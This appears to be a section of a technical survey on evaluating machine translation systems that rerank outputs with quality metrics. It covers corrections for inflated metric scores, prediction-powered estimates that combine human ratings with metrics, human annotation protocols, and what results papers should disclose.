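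| Method | All pairs with Tower | Tower against strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX-XL | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

Over all pairs, MintAdjust ranks systems with almost the same accuracy as uncorrected COMET (its advantage is 0.0001), although Pombal and colleagues conclude that it is more accurate than the metrics they compared it with. Larger changes for individual language pairs cancel out in the average. Accuracy rose for seven of the 11 language pairs, most for English to Japanese (from 0.548 to 0.602), but fell for English to Ukrainian (from 0.814 to 0.715).

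The gain among strong systems is still only 0.0071. Six language pairs did not change, and over half of the total gain came from Japanese to Chinese, where accuracy rose only from 0.218 to 0.266. A metric that gave the two systems in every comparison even odds of being better would score at least 0.5, so the corrected scores for Japanese to Chinese still strongly favored the wrong systems. Each language pair contributes at most three comparisons to this column.

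The measure also favours metrics that track adequacy, as the WMT tests do. Shayegh and colleagues found that CometKiwi beat their version of MetricX under the standard set-up but lost to it when they balanced adequacy and fluency. Since a change in the test can reverse a ranking, a difference of a few thousandths isn't enough reason to choose one method over another.

Some other versions did better. The best one trained the forest on all the other systems' translations, used only metrics that need a reference, and scored 0.8656 over all pairs. But Pombal and colleagues tried 18 versions on the same test data, so the optimizer's curse applies to this score. Reference-based metrics gave the best result with every choice of training translations, which suggests that part of the gain is real. Outsiders can also use the method, because a forest trained only on Claude's translations did nearly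 as well as one trained on Tower's own greedy output.

Switching from COMET to another ordinary metric (xCOMET, MetricX or chrF) made the ranking of Tower less accurate in both columns. In this contest, following the usual advice to switch metrics would have been slightly worse than keeping COMET.

These results come from one reranked system, so MintAdjust might do better where the inflation is larger. Kovacs and colleagues also suggest having people annotate reranked translations and training a metric on those annotations. They expect this to be slow and expensive, and the resulting metric might not work for output chosen in some other way.

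### Using a metric to stretch human ratings

Metrics can also supplement human ratings. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, have people rate a random sample of segments and run the metric on many more. The human ratings determine what is estimated, and the metric only makes the estimate more precise. They call this prediction-powered evaluation, after prediction-powered inference, a general statistical method.

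Suppose systems A and B have translated the same segments. For each segment, let D be the human score of B minus the human score of A, and let F be the same difference according to the metric. People have rated L of the segments, which gives both D and F. For the other U segments, only F is known. The estimate of B's lead is

estimate = λ × (mean of F over the U unrated segments) + mean of (D − λF) over the L rated segments

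λ sets how much the metric contributes to the estimate. With λ = 0, the estimate is the average human rating. With λ = 1, it is the metric's average score on the unrated segments plus a correction, the average difference between the human ratings and the metric's scores on the rated segments.

The estimate is right on average for any λ fixed in advance, however biased the metric is. Call B's true lead δ, and let ν be the lead that the metric would report over an unlimited number of such segments. Because the rated segments are a random sample, F averages ν in both groups. The expected value of the estimate is therefore

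λν + (δ − λν) = δ

All of the metric's bias is in ν, which cancels out.

For example, suppose B is a reranked system, and the metric puts it ahead of A by 1.5 points on every segment. People rate a random sample and put B behind by 0.4 on average. With λ = 1, the estimate is

1.5 + (−0.4 − 1.5) = −0.4

The metric's higher scores for B have no effect. In this case they are not useful either, because B's lead is the same on every segment and so doesn't show which segments suited B.

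The metric helps when F varies. Suppose B's metric lead is still 1.5 on the unrated segments but 1.8 on the rated ones. The rated segments seem to suit B better by chance, so the human average of −0.4 is probably a little too high. With λ = 0.5, the estimate becomes −0.4 + 0.5 × (1.5 − 1.8) = −0.55.

### How much rating it saves

The best λ depends on how closely the metric's differences follow the human ones:

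best λ = Cov(D, F) / ((1 + L/U) × Var(F))

With this value, the method removes the following share of the variance that the human ratings alone would leave:

share removed = U/(L + U) × ρ²

Here ρ is the correlation between D and F. With 200 rated segments, 1,800 unrated ones and ρ = 0.5, the share is 0.9 × 0.25, or about 22%. The 200 ratings are then as informative as 258 would be without the metric. This is a useful gain, but it shrinks the margin of error by only 12%. Adding more unrated segments would barely help, because even an unlimited number would raise the share to only 25%.

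Real metrics fall short of this example. Gao, Sicilia and Shi averaged ρ² over all pairs of systems in several WMT datasets, which gives the share of human ratings that each metric would save if unrated segments were plentiful. For English to German in 2022, a version of MetricX would save the most, at 15.5%, compared with 14.0% for COMET-22 and 1.3% for BLEU. For English to Russian, the best metric would save 13.5%. Metrics predict the difference in human ratings between two translations of a segment less well than they predict the rating of either one. Across the six datasets and all the metrics, the average correlation was between 0.17 and 0.25 for differences and between 0.27 and 0.43 for single translations.

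The savings are probably smaller still when the metric has already chosen the translations. In the normal model with s_Q = s_E, score and quality share half of their variance across all candidates. Across the winners of 128-candidate pools, they share only about 15%, because the winners' scores are all high and hardly differ. The estimate stays unbiased, but the selection metric's scores do little to predict which winners are good. A different metric would work better in the formula.

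Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested the method on six fully rated WMT datasets, treating the ratings as the truth. They drew 20 to 200 rated segments and 800 unrated ones at random, repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size, and checked how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true difference. Intervals based only on the LLM judge GEMBA were very narrow and contained the true difference about 30% of the time. The prediction-powered intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human ratings alone.

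In simulations with two equally good systems and only 20 rated segments, the standard version of the test found a difference in up to 12.3% of trials instead of the intended 5%, mainly because 20 ratings are too few to estimate λ and the variances well. A permutation test kept the rate between 4.8% and 5.1%. It subtracts the metric's average lead, then repeatedly flips the signs of D and F together on randomly chosen segments and counts how often the resulting lead is as large as the observed one. This test assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically around their average.

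Both systems should translate the same segments, because a hard segment tends to lower both scores and taking the difference cancels this out. With human ratings alone, using separate segments for each system raised the variance by 16% to 181% on average, depending on the dataset. The method treats the human score as the truth and doesn't model disagreement between annotators. If annotators all tend to prefer reranked text even when it isn't better, the estimate will have the same bias.

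### What human evaluation has to get right

The proof that the metric's bias cancels depends on random sampling. If a team sends annotators only the segments on which two metrics disagree, F has a different average on the rated segments than on the rest, and part of the bias stays in the estimate. Even an estimate based only on human ratings would describe just the disputed segments. A team that wants extra ratings for some kind of text can sample at random within each kind and weight the results by how common each kind is.

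Annotators shouldn't know which system produced a translation or whether it was reranked, and they should see the translations in random order. They should also see the surrounding text, because a translation can be fluent and plausible by itself but wrong in context. In the example from Kovacs and colleagues, the translation wrongly has the seller say that nothing is in stock. That error is hard to catch without the previous sentence, in which the customer asks whether the order has shipped.

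One rater per segment is a weak basis for a close comparison. Kovacs and colleagues had the same person rate every version of a segment, which stops a strict rater from penalising one system more than another, but that person's taste can still decide the result for the segment. *FiRE* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used three annotators for each pair of Chinese translations, had them judge faithfulness, fluency, style and overall quality separately, and took the majority verdict. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was between 0.66 and 0.81 for faithfulness and between 0.57 and 0.62 for style. The researchers discarded the few pairs on which all three annotators gave different answers, which makes the comparisons look slightly clearer than they were.

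Evaluating systems on separate criteria can reveal weaknesses that a single score hides. In the same work, the language model DeepSeek-R1 compared six translation systems on each criterion. ALMA-13B-R, whose developers trained it to produce translations that metrics prefer, ranked at the top on CometKiwi but second from last on faithfulness. Because a language model judged faithfulness, the low ranking is a reason for human annotators to check whether the system invents content, not proof that it does.

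### Telling the best systems apart

A reranked system and a strong competitor often differ by only a point or two, so human ratings need to be precise enough to detect that. Contrastive ESA, the side-by-side protocol from Zouhar and colleagues, is meant to make them more precise. It shows several translations at once, limits scores to steps of 5 and explains the scale in writing. For instance, a score of 85 to 100 means that the translation keeps the full meaning, reads naturally and needs little or no proofreading.

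The main test used 97 English segments and ten Japanese translations of each, one by a professional. Annotators saw one to four translations at a time. The table shows some of the average scores.

| Translation | One at a time | Three at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.4 | 83.2 |
| Algharb (MBR and QE reranking) | 80.1 | 82.6 |
| Human | 75.5 | 81.3 |
| Claude 4 | 76.1 | 78.9 |
| CommandA-WMT (MBR and preference tuning) | 76.5 | 78.1 |

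The human translation ranked fifth, behind both metric-tuned systems, when annotators saw one version at a time. When they saw three at a time, it ranked third, clearly ahead of CommandA-WMT. Side-by-side viewing may have helped annotators recognise a better translation, but the difference could also be noise, and there is no outside standard for judging which order is right. Zouhar and colleagues did not test separately whether side-by-side viewing distinguishes the best systems more reliably.

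Their figures give a rough estimate of how many segments such a comparison needs. Two versions on the same screen differed by 12.9 points on average. If the differences are roughly normal, their standard deviation is about 16, so rating each of 97 segments once leaves a margin of error of about 3 points either way. The gap between Gemini and Algharb is 0.6 points, and reducing the margin of error to that size would take about 2,800 segments. Versions on different screens differed by 17.8 points on average, so the same precision would take about 5,300. Side-by-side rating would therefore nearly halve the number of segments, besides saving time on each one. This assumes that the scores were closer because there was less noise, but annotators may also give similar scores to translations they see together.

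Annotators marked fewer errors per segment with three versions on the screen (1.5) than with one (1.9), so they may have worked less thoroughly as well as faster. With three versions, they also contradicted their own earlier scores slightly more, by 10.5 points instead of 9.7. A translation scored about half a point lower, on average, when a stronger one was on the screen. That is nearly as large as the gap between the top two systems, so the versions shown together have to be chosen at random. Position on the screen made very little difference.

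A team with a small budget may not be able to tell two similar systems apart. It can still rule out large differences, which are the ones that matter most when an automatic metric shows a large gain.

### What to disclose

Readers can discount an inflated score only if they know how a metric was used to produce it. The English-to-Chinese results from Tan and colleagues, who selected outputs with CometKiwi, show how much this information can change the conclusion.

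| System | xCOMET | Remedy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 77.8 | 67.6 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, best of 1,024 | 80.1 | 67.5 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, one sample | 76.4 | 66.8 | 37.5 |

The small open model's lead over Claude in the first two xCOMET scores comes entirely from reranking, since the third row shows that it is behind without selection. A reader who saw only the first two scores would conclude that it translates better than Claude. xCOMET is also in the same family as the metric used for selection. The two systems are level on Remedy, which is trained on human preferences.

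The score without reranking, on the same test set and metrics, is the most important thing to disclose. Tan and colleagues give the score of a single random sample. Greedy decoding is the better baseline because users would otherwise run it, and a report can easily include both scores.

A team reporting results should name every metric, with its version, that was used to filter training data, train or tune the system, set a reranker's weights, or pick the final outputs. Readers need this list to judge a claim that the evaluation metrics are independent. It must include LLM judges and their prompts, since a published judge prompt can also serve as a training reward. Metrics used for filtering and tuning are easy to leave out because those steps happened earlier, perhaps at another company. If the team builds on a model whose developers don't disclose how they trained it, the team should state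 that this part is unknown.

Papers should report the pool size with every reranked score, because leading with eight candidates doesn't establish that a system would lead with 1,024. Readers also need the sampling settings, which affect how many bad candidates enter the pool, and the number of pool sizes and metrics the team tried before choosing. Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0 from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability, and reported results for pools of one to 1,024 candidates.

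Selection also takes computation, which can make a comparison unfair even when the scores are accurate. Tan and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, a larger model generally translated better than a smaller one choosing among many candidates. The smaller model's advantage was that it needed less memory, with the 14-billion-parameter model requiring at least 28 gigabytes and the 72-billion-parameter model about 114.

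Publishing the translations from before and after reranking helps more than any description. Other researchers can then apply metrics the team didn't use, train a correction such as MintAdjust on the output from before reranking, or pay annotators to compare the two versions.
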